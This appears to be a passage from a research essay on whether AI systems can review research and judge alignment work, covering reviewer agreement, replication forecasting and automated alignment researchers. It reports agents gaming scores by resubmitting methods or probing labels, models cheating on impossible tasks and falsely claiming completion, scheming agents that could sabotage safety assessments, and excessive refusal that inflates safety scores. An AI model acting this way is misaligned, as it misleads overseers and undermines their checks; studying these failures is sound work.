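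The humans clearly did better than this AI, but it was a small model from 2024 that read only titles and abstracts, so we can infer little from this about current models reading whole papers. The AI's group scores still predicted citations after Huang and Zhou controlled for the human scores (0.304), so they contained some information that the reviewers missed.

The human figure is also higher than it would be at a real conference. Huang and Zhou chose similar numbers of papers at most score levels, which made the scores nearly twice as spread out as usual. Under the formula above, 0.568 corresponds to roughly 0.35 across all ICLR submissions, close to the 0.30 implied for NeurIPS 2014. Among accepted papers, the correlation was 0.430, much higher than in 2014, but that comes from only 74 papers in the same spread-out sample.

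In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the opposite result. They trained a small language model to give higher ratings to papers that later collected more citations, then tested it on 1,000 papers that a conference had rejected but another venue had published. Its ratings correlated with citations at 0.776, compared with 0.492 for human ratings. For accepted papers, the correlations were 0.427 for the model and 0.18 for humans.

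The correlation of 0.492 between human ratings and citations is hard to reconcile with the study's other data. A correlation that strong should put the average rating of the most-cited tenth of papers about 1.7 standard deviations above that of the least-cited tenth. The actual averages were nearly the same, at 5.32 and 5.06 on a ten-point scale. Rasool and colleagues also chose the test papers for being highly cited, which an editor couldn't do in advance. Even if the result holds up, an AI rewarded for predicting citations may have learned only which topics are popular.

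### National research assessments

Experts grade published work from every university for the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), and the grades determine funding. Thelwall (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, collected AI scores for 96,800 articles from the 2021 assessment. He reports that in most fields ChatGPT's scores track human judgements more closely than some citation-based measures do. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) reports that the correlations are strongest in the health and physical sciences and weakest in the arts and humanities.

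The REF destroyed its grades for individual articles, so nobody can check the AI against them. Thelwall used each department's average grade instead, which meant that an AI could not score better by telling a department's good articles from its bad ones. It could in principle score better by recognising a famous department, but *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) cites tests in which ChatGPT could rarely identify an article's department or journal from its title and abstract.

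Fletcher, Khan and Fletcher (2025), in *Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education*, had ChatGPT score 822 business papers and set the grade boundaries so that the totals matched the published results. The match is therefore not evidence that the AI's scores were right.

A more basic limitation is that the REF grades are themselves expert judgments, made later and by different people. These experts have the advantage of seeing how a paper was received, but an AI that predicted their grades perfectly would still only have predicted a panel's judgments.

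*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) describes earlier work in which AI scores were about equally useful whether the AI read the full text or just the title and abstract. If the AI had been checking the research, its scores would presumably have been more useful when it read the full text.

### Which findings will replicate?

Replication is a better test of whether a result is true. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports replications of 274 published claims, of which 151 (55.1%) showed a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. The samples were large enough that the replications would rarely have missed a real effect of the original size.

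The same research programme, SCORE, had people and machines predict which claims would replicate. Human experts were fairly good at this and machine-learning systems were unreliable, according to the University of Virginia's *UVA-Led Global Research Team Aims to Understand What Makes Research Findings Credible*. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, 2026) found that the systems matched the general pattern of human forecasts modestly well but couldn't predict which claims would replicate. They had designed the systems to predict experts' opinions, using methods such as knowledge graphs and simulated markets, so the failure is weak evidence about what today's best language models could do.

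In a more recent open competition, described in the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, teams submitted automated forecasts of whether claims would replicate. The organisers graded them by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the claim replicated, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Forecasting 50% for every claim scores 0.25, and none of the ten teams in the first round beat that on 132 claims. Scores dipped below 0.25 in the second round, but the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* notes that forecasts for the claims that failed were still too high. Beating 0.25 also takes very little skill. If 55% of claims replicate, someone who forecasts 55% for all of them scores 0.247 without reading any.

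Prediction markets do better. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a finding replicates, and the price serves as the forecast. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compares market prices with a purely statistical measure on 70 replicated studies. Both predicted the outcomes well, although the markets were too optimistic. The statistical measure's success suggests that a forecaster can predict replication well without any knowledge of the subject.

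### Predicting the results of experiments

Three projects have asked AI and human experts to predict the same experimental results. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench from 200 recent abstracts. Each came in two versions, the original and one altered to change the result, and 171 neuroscientists tried to pick the original. The AI's choice was the version whose words it gave higher probabilities.

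*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human judgments of which of two machine learning ideas had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The AI was GPT-4.1, trained further on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and able to search for older papers. The human answer was the majority vote of five researchers. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology.

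| | Human experts | AI |
|---|---|---|
| BrainBench (guessing gives 50%) | 63.4% | 81.4%, average of 15 models |
| Machine learning ideas (guessing gives 50%) | 48.9% | 64.4% |
| SciPredict (several question formats) | about 20% | 14–26%, depending on the model |

The BrainBench result is the best supported. Even the experts who rated their knowledge of a topic most highly were only 66.2% accurate. Luo and colleagues checked for memorised answers by looking for text that was hard to compress yet unusually predictable to the models. They found this pattern in the Gettysburg Address but not in the abstracts. The models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared in their training data.

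The abstracts may still leak the result in a subtler way. Authors write the opening of an abstract after they know the result, so the framing may hint at it, and an altered result may fit the rest of the abstract slightly less well. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they were using the rest of the abstract, but they might have been either reasoning from the methods to the result or noticing a mismatch. The humans had the same hints, so the AI did beat them, but the task may have been easier than forecasting.

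The AI's lead on machine learning ideas is less secure. It judged 29 of 45 pairs correctly (64.4%) and humans judged 22 correctly (48.9%), a gap that could easily be chance. The AI scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, but nobody tested humans on those. To guard against leaks, Wen and colleagues required at least one idea in each pair to be newer than the model's training data. They also tested the AI on unpublished ideas, where it scored 63.6%. Both ideas in a pair came from the same paper, and papers usually report that their own new method wins, so an AI could do well by picking the newer idea. But the AI's accuracy was similar when the older idea had won, which suggests that it wasn't relying on this shortcut.

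Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 51%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. But they counted an answer as wrong if the model changed it when they swapped the order of the ideas. Guessing separately for each order would score 25%, so GPT-4.1 may have done somewhat better than guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) later reported that a much smaller model trained for a similar task scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. GPT-5 scored lower even though it may have seen some of the answers, since the main test included older papers.

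Experts and models both predicted poorly on SciPredict, but the experts could tell which of their predictions were likely to be right. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time, however predictable they considered the outcome. This matters for reviewing because a reviewer who can't tell a sound objection from a guess will send authors after many false problems. The weakness may not extend to all AI forecasts, because the models in BrainBench were more often right when they were more confident.

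Newer models are useful forecasters of machine learning experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI systems propose and run changes to programs for eight prediction tasks, then asked five models how much each change would help or hurt. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of 269 changes, and its forecasts correlated at 0.70 with the actual effects. The results were new, so no model could have memorised them, but the tasks came from public competitions, and the models may have known which techniques worked. Bansal and colleagues report no human forecasts for comparison.

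One practical test of forecasts is whether they save computing. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts to decide which of several partly finished training runs to continue. For the initial training of language models, this came within 1% of the best result, on average, and used 34% to 43% less computing than continuing the runs that were currently ahead. It gave no advantage for later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning.

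In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared how well AI and people choose experiments. They gave 24 experts and 20 models open-ended research problems and let them design one experiment after another, while a separate AI wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's results with 2.3 times less compute (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is strong evidence that AI can now beat experts at a part of research that depends on judgement, at least on problems with a clear score.

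Forecasting whether a scientific advance will happen at all looks much harder. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 was right on only 49% of these yes-or-no questions, although it picked the correct mechanism from four options 79% of the time. It did no better on yes-or-no questions about advances published before its training data ended, so these questions may have been confusing for reasons unrelated to forecasting. For example, very specific claims may sound unlikely whether or not they are true.

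### A good forecaster can miss a flawed measurement

Suppose researchers test a reading programme with an exam that reuses passages from the lessons. A forecaster who knows that such programmes usually report gains predicts higher scores, and the scores rise. Another team repeats the study with the same exam and gets the same result. But the children may not read any better. A reviewer who objected to the exam would be correct, but neither the accurate forecast nor the replication would show it. Noticing the flaw should even make a forecaster more confident that the scores will rise.

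Some forecasting methods succeed without reading a study the way a reviewer would. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text written backwards also excel at BrainBench, and concludes that language models are general pattern learners. In *rTaste* (2026), six AI agents designed small experiments and forecast the results. The agents did their own reading and searching, but their forecasts weren't measurably better than those of a model that saw only the original paper and the experimental plans.

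Jaffe and Sherburn judge that models are worse than human experts at deciding whether a result is significant, a skill that reviewing a paper requires, even though the best model is better at finding experiments that raise the score. The best human researchers in their data first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a different random seed.

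Forecasts can still test a reviewer if somebody chooses an experiment that tests the criticism. The reviewer of the reading study could predict that the gains will disappear on an exam with new passages, while a reviewer who thought the exam was fine would predict that they will remain. Running that experiment would show who was right. An AI and a human could compete this way on many papers, but somebody has to first raise the objection and then pay for the experiment.

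### Delay, noise and gaming

| Standard | Delay | Main source of noise | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | One to several years | Popularity of the topic and publicity | Cite friends, promote papers, follow fashions |
| National assessment | Up to about seven years | Disagreement within the panel | Write to please the panel |
| Replication | Often years | Differences between the two studies | Hard if an independent team runs the replication |
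| New experiments | Hours to months | Variation between runs | Choose experiments with obvious results |

Delay matters more for AI than for people because several generations of models may appear before the results arrive. In alignment, some outcomes would also be too dangerous to wait for. Another problem is that few slow outcomes are available. Suppose experts forecast replications correctly 65% of the time and an AI 75% of the time. By the same calculation as for planted errors, detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 325 claims for each, more than the 274 that the SCORE researchers tried to replicate.

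New experiments give the fastest answers. Jaffe and Sherburn could collect 1,173 results for a side test of forecasting, but they deliberately chose problems that are quick to score. When they withheld the scoring method on four of these problems, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. Much research has no agreed scoring method at all.

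## Which alignment research can be checked without relying on reviewers?

Some alignment research has an agreed scoring method, so a computer can check the result without relying on a reviewer's opinion. AI agents did very well at this kind of research in 2026. But people still had to choose what to measure and decide what the results mean for other models, and experts can disagree about both.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

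*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, so competent experts may disagree, for example about what a paper's results imply.

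Some fuzzy tasks are easy. It's hard to define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but people rarely disagree about whether it does. Fuzzy tasks are difficult when human judgement is systematically wrong, because reviewers could then all agree and still be mistaken.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment involves more fuzzy tasks than research on making models more capable. Developers who want a model to be better at mathematics can train it, test it and try again, but they can't safely release a powerful model to find out whether it would cause serious harm. They have to measure something else, such as its honesty in a test, and judge how much that reveals.

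Even tasks that look clear-cut require judgement. In automated red teaming, an AI system attacks a model to expose bad behaviour, producing transcripts that anyone can read. But a person or an AI has to choose which behaviours to look for, build the test environment and interpret what the model did.

### A criticism that a computer can check

Few research results are as clear-cut as a machine-checked proof. In early August 2026, *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) presented a fast algorithm for a problem closely related to those that some new encryption standards rely on. Twelve days later, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026) posted a proof that the algorithm can't work. They showed that it would behave almost identically if it used only the most significant third of certain numbers it measures, and that this isn't enough to find the answer. *Daniel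 Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (PostQuantum, 2026) explains that the flaw is in the algorithm itself, so a better analysis wouldn't fix it.

Gupte and colleagues also released their results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Their work criticizes a paper, as a review does, but nobody has to weigh their reputation against Simon's to judge it. If the computer accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions.

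People still need to check that the definitions in the Lean code describe Simon's algorithm. This is usually much less work than following the proof, but it can matter. After OpenAI published a Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow, The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that the published result was narrower than the company had suggested in its announcement.

### One number for a research result

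Most alignment research consists of experiments rather than proofs, but an experiment can still be fairly clear-cut if the researchers decide in advance how to score it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues did this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), which tested whether AI agents could make progress on the alignment problem of training a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. This setup stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. In the main experiment, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

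The score is called performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

"Accuracy with correct labels" is the strong model's accuracy when it is trained on correct answers instead of the weak teacher's. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels. If the strong model reaches 75% when trained on the teacher's answers, it has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points between 60% and 80%, so the PGR is 0.75.

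Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, far more than two people could in a week, and they were free to invent methods while the people tuned existing ones. The comparison therefore shows that the agents found a method that worked on this problem, but not that an agent is a better researcher than a person.

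The agents' ideas did not have to convince anyone. Wen and colleagues report that the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Had those researchers reviewed the ideas as proposals, they might have rejected some of the best ones.

Human opinion still affects the score, because the correct labels record people's preferences between replies. But those preferences are collected before the research begins, and every method is scored against the same labels.

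The score could also be misleading. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and one trick was to learn the correct label by changing a single answer and seeing whether the score rose. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports that the researchers disqualified entries that gamed the test. They also tried two of the agents' best methods on new kinds of data. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

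### Ten alignment failures

A larger Anthropic study followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it. If an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result. The agents knew which benchmarks they had to improve but never saw the test questions, and they couldn't train the model on a stronger model's answers.

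Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

They then combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. Suppose a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third. The ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3), or 40%. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero overall, so an agent can't do well by improving only the easiest benchmark.

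| Failure | Behaviour that the benchmarks penalise | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something it knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request that is disguised | 67% |
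| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

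Chen and colleagues then tested whether the methods had fixed the behaviour or only raised these scores. For each failure, they hid one benchmark from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures.

They also used Petri, an open-ended audit in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model being tested. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation. The trained models were safer than the untrained ones on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. They also applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvements on the hidden benchmarks persisted.

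This design avoids the disagreement that makes conference decisions noisy. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and no panel had to decide which were original or promising. Two extra runs suggest that a panel's preference for original ideas might not have helped. In these runs, agents could test only ideas that an AI judge considered surprising. The winning methods did as well or better on the benchmarks, but in the audit the surprising method was much safer on power seeking and less safe on sycophancy.

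The short papers could also be a good test of AI reviewers, because the agents wrote each one before seeing its results and couldn't revise it afterwards. An AI reviewer and a human expert could read the same papers and predict which methods would work, and their predictions could then be compared with the recorded scores.

### What the human baseline shows

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and proposed methods for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the best AI method closed 82% of the gap and the best human idea closed about 68%.

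The humans submitted written proposals for the research team to implement and couldn't see a score and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. A first attempt can easily score zero because the score is a geometric mean, which is zero if even one benchmark doesn't improve. A researcher who saw that result would try to fix it, as the agents did.

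The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. Five worked at once, so this took about 32 hours of agent time. Chen and colleagues report that running an agent costs roughly $4 an hour, which puts the total at about $130, excluding compute for training. They paid the human researchers $150 an hour. The comparison is strong evidence that agents can search for methods cheaply when they get a score after every attempt. It doesn't show that agents have better ideas than people, and Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison.

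A follow-up experiment suggests that iteration mattered more than the starting idea. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs of agents from the human ideas, one per run, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores. The agents could abandon a human idea if something else worked better, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the starting idea. Still, human researchers might have closed much of the gap if they had been able to test and revise their work.

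Anthropic's summary of the study makes the difference between automated and human researchers look larger than it is. It reports that automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. But the 85% is an average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is an average of all six human ideas, including the bad ones.

### The best of 150 noisy scores

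The agents' results also benefit from luck, because the reported score is the highest of roughly 150 for each failure. Suppose every method truly closes 50% of the gap, but random noise typically moves a score by 4 percentage points, which is plausible for three benchmarks of about 200 questions each. The highest score would be about 55% after five methods, 58% after 30 and 61% after 150. The top method of the 150 would look 11 points better than the typical one, but would score about 50% on a fresh test.

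The inflation is smaller when the methods really differ. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 8 points around 50%, with the same noise as before. The best of 150 would score about 74% on average, but its true score would be about 69%. It would be a good method with a score about 5 points too high. Luck of that size could explain part of the best AI method's 14-point lead over the best human idea on deception. It couldn't plausibly explain the result on jailbreaks, where the best AI method closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea about 10%.

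Agents can exploit the noise deliberately. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of the runs for cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a luckier score. In the weak-to-strong study, some agents trained a model many times from different random starting points, kept the version that scored best and used it to train the next model. Wen and colleagues note that unlimited submissions in effect turned their final test into part of the training process.

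The remedy is to evaluate the winning method with a test that wasn't used to choose it. The hidden benchmark was such a test for the top-scoring methods. Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit, so the audit was the independent test of those choices.

For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the benchmark ranking and scored them from 1 (safest) to 10. The audit suggests that the highest benchmark scores mean little.

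| | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The benchmarks separated bad methods from decent ones but barely separated decent ones from the best, much as conference reviewers do with papers. Luck in the top scores may be one reason. Chen and colleagues suggest others, including that small models may have little room to become safer, but they caution that the question can't be settled with so few methods.

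### Choosing what to measure

Benchmark scores determine which method wins, but people chose the benchmarks. For each candidate benchmark, Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 test items and 25 of a model's responses. They checked whether the labels were correct and whether the responses showed the bad behaviour or just a misunderstanding of the test. The second question is fuzzy, and even the first is hard to settle with 25 items. If 5% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, a sample of 25 items would contain no wrong labels 28% of the time.

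Results can depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 69% on the hidden one. But it closed only 2% on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third. Someone who had looked only at the first and hidden benchmarks would have concluded that the method worked in general.

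Researchers also have to define the failure. The deception benchmarks cover models that lie under pressure. Chen and colleagues treat lying on instruction as a different mechanism, which may need a different fix. They deliberately chose hidden benchmarks that test the same mechanism as the visible ones, so the 82% for deception applies only to lying under pressure. Researchers have to judge whether that result is relevant to a model that deceives its developers to pursue its own goals. Anthropic adds that some failures are so rare or so new that no benchmark exists for them.

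Some of the scoring also relies on AI judgement. Language models grade the answers on some benchmarks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge in Petri. Claude also produced the agents' methods, so if Claude models share a blind spot, a method could leave a problem unfixed and still pass the audit.

A model can look safer by refusing more requests, so measuring safety alone would have rewarded excessive refusal. In a larger experiment, agents spent a week trying to fix ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6%. Another scored 48.0%, but it made the model more reluctant to help with harmless requests, raising its excessive-refusal rating from 1.01 to 1.87 on a ten-point scale. Chen and colleagues rejected it because they had decided in advance to allow no measurable increase. A different team might have accepted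 that increase in exchange for more than twice the safety score, and no benchmark can determine which choice is right.

The checks on general ability involved a similar choice, since a method failed only if the model became clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. All ten winning methods lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, but the test was too small to distinguish drops of that size from chance. Chen and colleagues say that their check can rule out a collapse in ability but not a smaller decline.

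### From small models to large ones

Developers mainly want to know whether a method will work on their most capable models. A method that still works on a model 4.7 times larger is encouraging, but the largest model in that test had only 14 billion parameters. In the weak-to-strong study, however, when Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they adapted the method poorly, because they tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences.

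Chen and colleagues had more success with a recent model. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on it, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 used Petri scores to choose among its attempts, so the audit was no longer an independent test. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

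More experiments could answer some of these questions, such as whether a method works on a particular larger model, but they can't directly show how a model will behave in situations too dangerous to create, or whether a future model will fail in ways that today's models don't. Researchers have to infer these things from the evidence they have, and an error in the inference could go undetected even if every benchmark score is correct.

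## What follows for plans to let AI judge the rest of alignment research?

A leading proposal is to have AI systems do the fuzzy parts of alignment research too, and eventually judge whether the next, more capable model is safe. Supporters argue that people can check such work even if they couldn't have done it themselves. Critics reply that people would check it badly without noticing on the questions that matter most.

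### Is checking easier than doing?

Jan Leike, who co-led an alignment team at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, has been one of the plan's main advocates. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), he proposed building an AI system that helps people find better alignment methods, instead of trying to solve the whole problem at once. On the podcast AXRP (*Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023), he described handing the research to AI task by task until AI does at least 99% of it.

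The plan saves time only if checking research is much easier than doing it. Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) gives the examples of football fans, who can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers, who can compare smartphones they couldn't build. For research, he cites the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, in which two committees judged the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet the committees agreed on 77% of their decisions, and on 94% for orals and spotlights, which he calls incredibly high.

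These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. An AI that rejected every paper would also have agreed with a committee 77% of the time. The 94% appears to include all the papers that neither committee chose for an oral or spotlight. The committees chose 29 and 25 of the 882 papers, with only 3 in common, so they disagreed about 48 papers and agreed on the other 94.6%. If they had picked the same numbers of papers at random, they would have agreed on 94.1%.

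A weaker version of the argument holds. Reviewers agreed on accept/reject decisions clearly more often than chance, with about 1% of the authors' effort, and Leike is right that it would have counted against his plan if they hadn't. But their agreement shows only that they partly share a standard. Leike acknowledges that the evidence is about writing papers that get into NeurIPS, which may not be the same as advancing knowledge.

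He also argues that if checking alignment research weren't easier than doing it, human researchers would struggle too. Someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else, so every AI developer would have to solve it again. This is a good reason to hope checking is easier, but it isn't evidence that it is.

Leike acknowledges important exceptions. A malicious AI could hide a flaw in a training program by controlling the program's random numbers, and a reviewer who didn't know the trick would miss the flaw. If the program might be dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

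Leike reported in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that AI was writing almost all of his team's research code by January 2026. But the team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025. He doesn't think this has to block the plan. Researchers can score many kinds of alignment work. For the rest, they could write detailed marking criteria, let models try many ideas and keep the interesting results, or have models replicate those results many times. He also says that decisions based on research taste take up very little of his team's time.

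But a quick decision can determine whether months of work are useful. Choosing a benchmark is quick compared with running thousands of experiments on it. If the benchmark measures the wrong thing, repeating the experiments won't reveal the problem, as with the reading exam described earlier.

### Judging the work or the worker

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. Someone checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics or find out who wrote and reviewed the book. Most judgements combine the two. A detective may believe an alibi because it's detailed and consistent, but those qualities are good evidence only because few people could invent such a story, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence coming from a superintelligent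 suspect.

Tests of AI reviewers are evidence about the process that produces their reviews. An AI that finds 70% of planted errors could still be wrong about a new paper, but we have some reason to trust its review if the paper resembles those in the test. Carlsmith describes how researchers might extend this trust to work they can't check. They could train an AI on physics problems of difficulty 1, test it at difficulty 2, and use the result to predict how it will do at difficulty 3. The prediction would fail if the AI gave honest answers only when it expected people to check them.

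People usually know that their colleagues are trying to get the right answer, but they have less reason to believe this about AI systems. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which is based on its author's experience, describes systems that oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of attempts. Impossible tasks create an unusually strong incentive to cheat, but research questions whose answers nobody can check may create a similar one.

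Carlsmith is most worried about what he calls conceptual research, where neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle a question before people have to act on the answer. Examples include theories about how an AI might come to deceive its developers, overall safety strategies, and the case for deploying a particular model. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, because other scientists could test its predictions. Carlsmith thinks people have a weak record of judging conceptual work, and cites persistent disagreements in philosophy and politics.

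He is much more optimistic about experimental alignment research, which he considers about as easy to evaluate as biology or physics, so he would automate it first and use it to develop better ways of evaluating conceptual research. But this plan still requires some conceptual judgement at the start, because somebody has to estimate the risk from many kinds of evidence before developers trust the first automated researchers.

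### How much do alignment researchers disagree?

Most of the available evidence is testimony. Leike wrote in 2022 that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether a given piece of conceptual work is real progress. Carlsmith says that people disagree about which existing research is good, and asks who would decide whether an AI had reached the level of the top human experts. He quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who complained that people had been unable to decide for ten years whether to believe him or another researcher, Paul Christiano, even though both were honest.

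None of these remarks includes a correlation or a kappa, so we can't tell from them whether alignment researchers agree more or less than NeurIPS reviewers. For experimental work, the NeurIPS figures are a reasonable first guess, since many of these papers go to the same conferences. Agreement could be lower for conceptual work, but it might not be, since the Norwegian and Austrian grant studies gave opposite results for the humanities. Carlsmith also notes that analytic philosophers often agree on which arguments are good while disagreeing on the big questions.

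A workshop or funder could measure how much reviewers of alignment research agree by sending 200 pieces to two reviewers each, without letting them see each other's scores. If the scores correlated at 0.30, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.17 to 0.42, which is narrow enough to show whether agreement is similar to that in the rest of machine learning. At three hours a review, this would take 1,200 hours, not much more than Leike's estimate for writing one NeurIPS paper. Separate scores for correctness and importance would make the result more useful.

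### How honest AI research could still mislead

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a series of increasingly capable AI agents. At each stage, the current agent and human researchers study the next agent and produce an overall safety assessment. This is an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming, where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the probability is high enough, developers deploy the new agent and use it to help assess its successor.

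An agent that was already scheming could sabotage this research. Bowkis and colleagues set that possibility aside and argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if every agent is honest.

Their argument starts with difficult, fuzzy tasks on which all reviewers can make the same mistake, such as judging what an honesty test shows about how a model would behave in a dangerous situation. Researchers then have to combine many such judgements, so they need to know whether the same mistake could affect several of them. Agents that learn these tasks from human feedback will also learn the mistakes in that feedback.

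Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to find. Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent might save a test of scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test what the researchers were looking for. Agents may also write more papers than people can read carefully, or rely on arguments that people can't follow. Copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistake in many papers.

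In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and they abandoned the idea after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. The delay did little harm. But if an alignment researcher wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe, developers may deploy it before anyone discovers the error.

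### Training an AI on what reviewers approve

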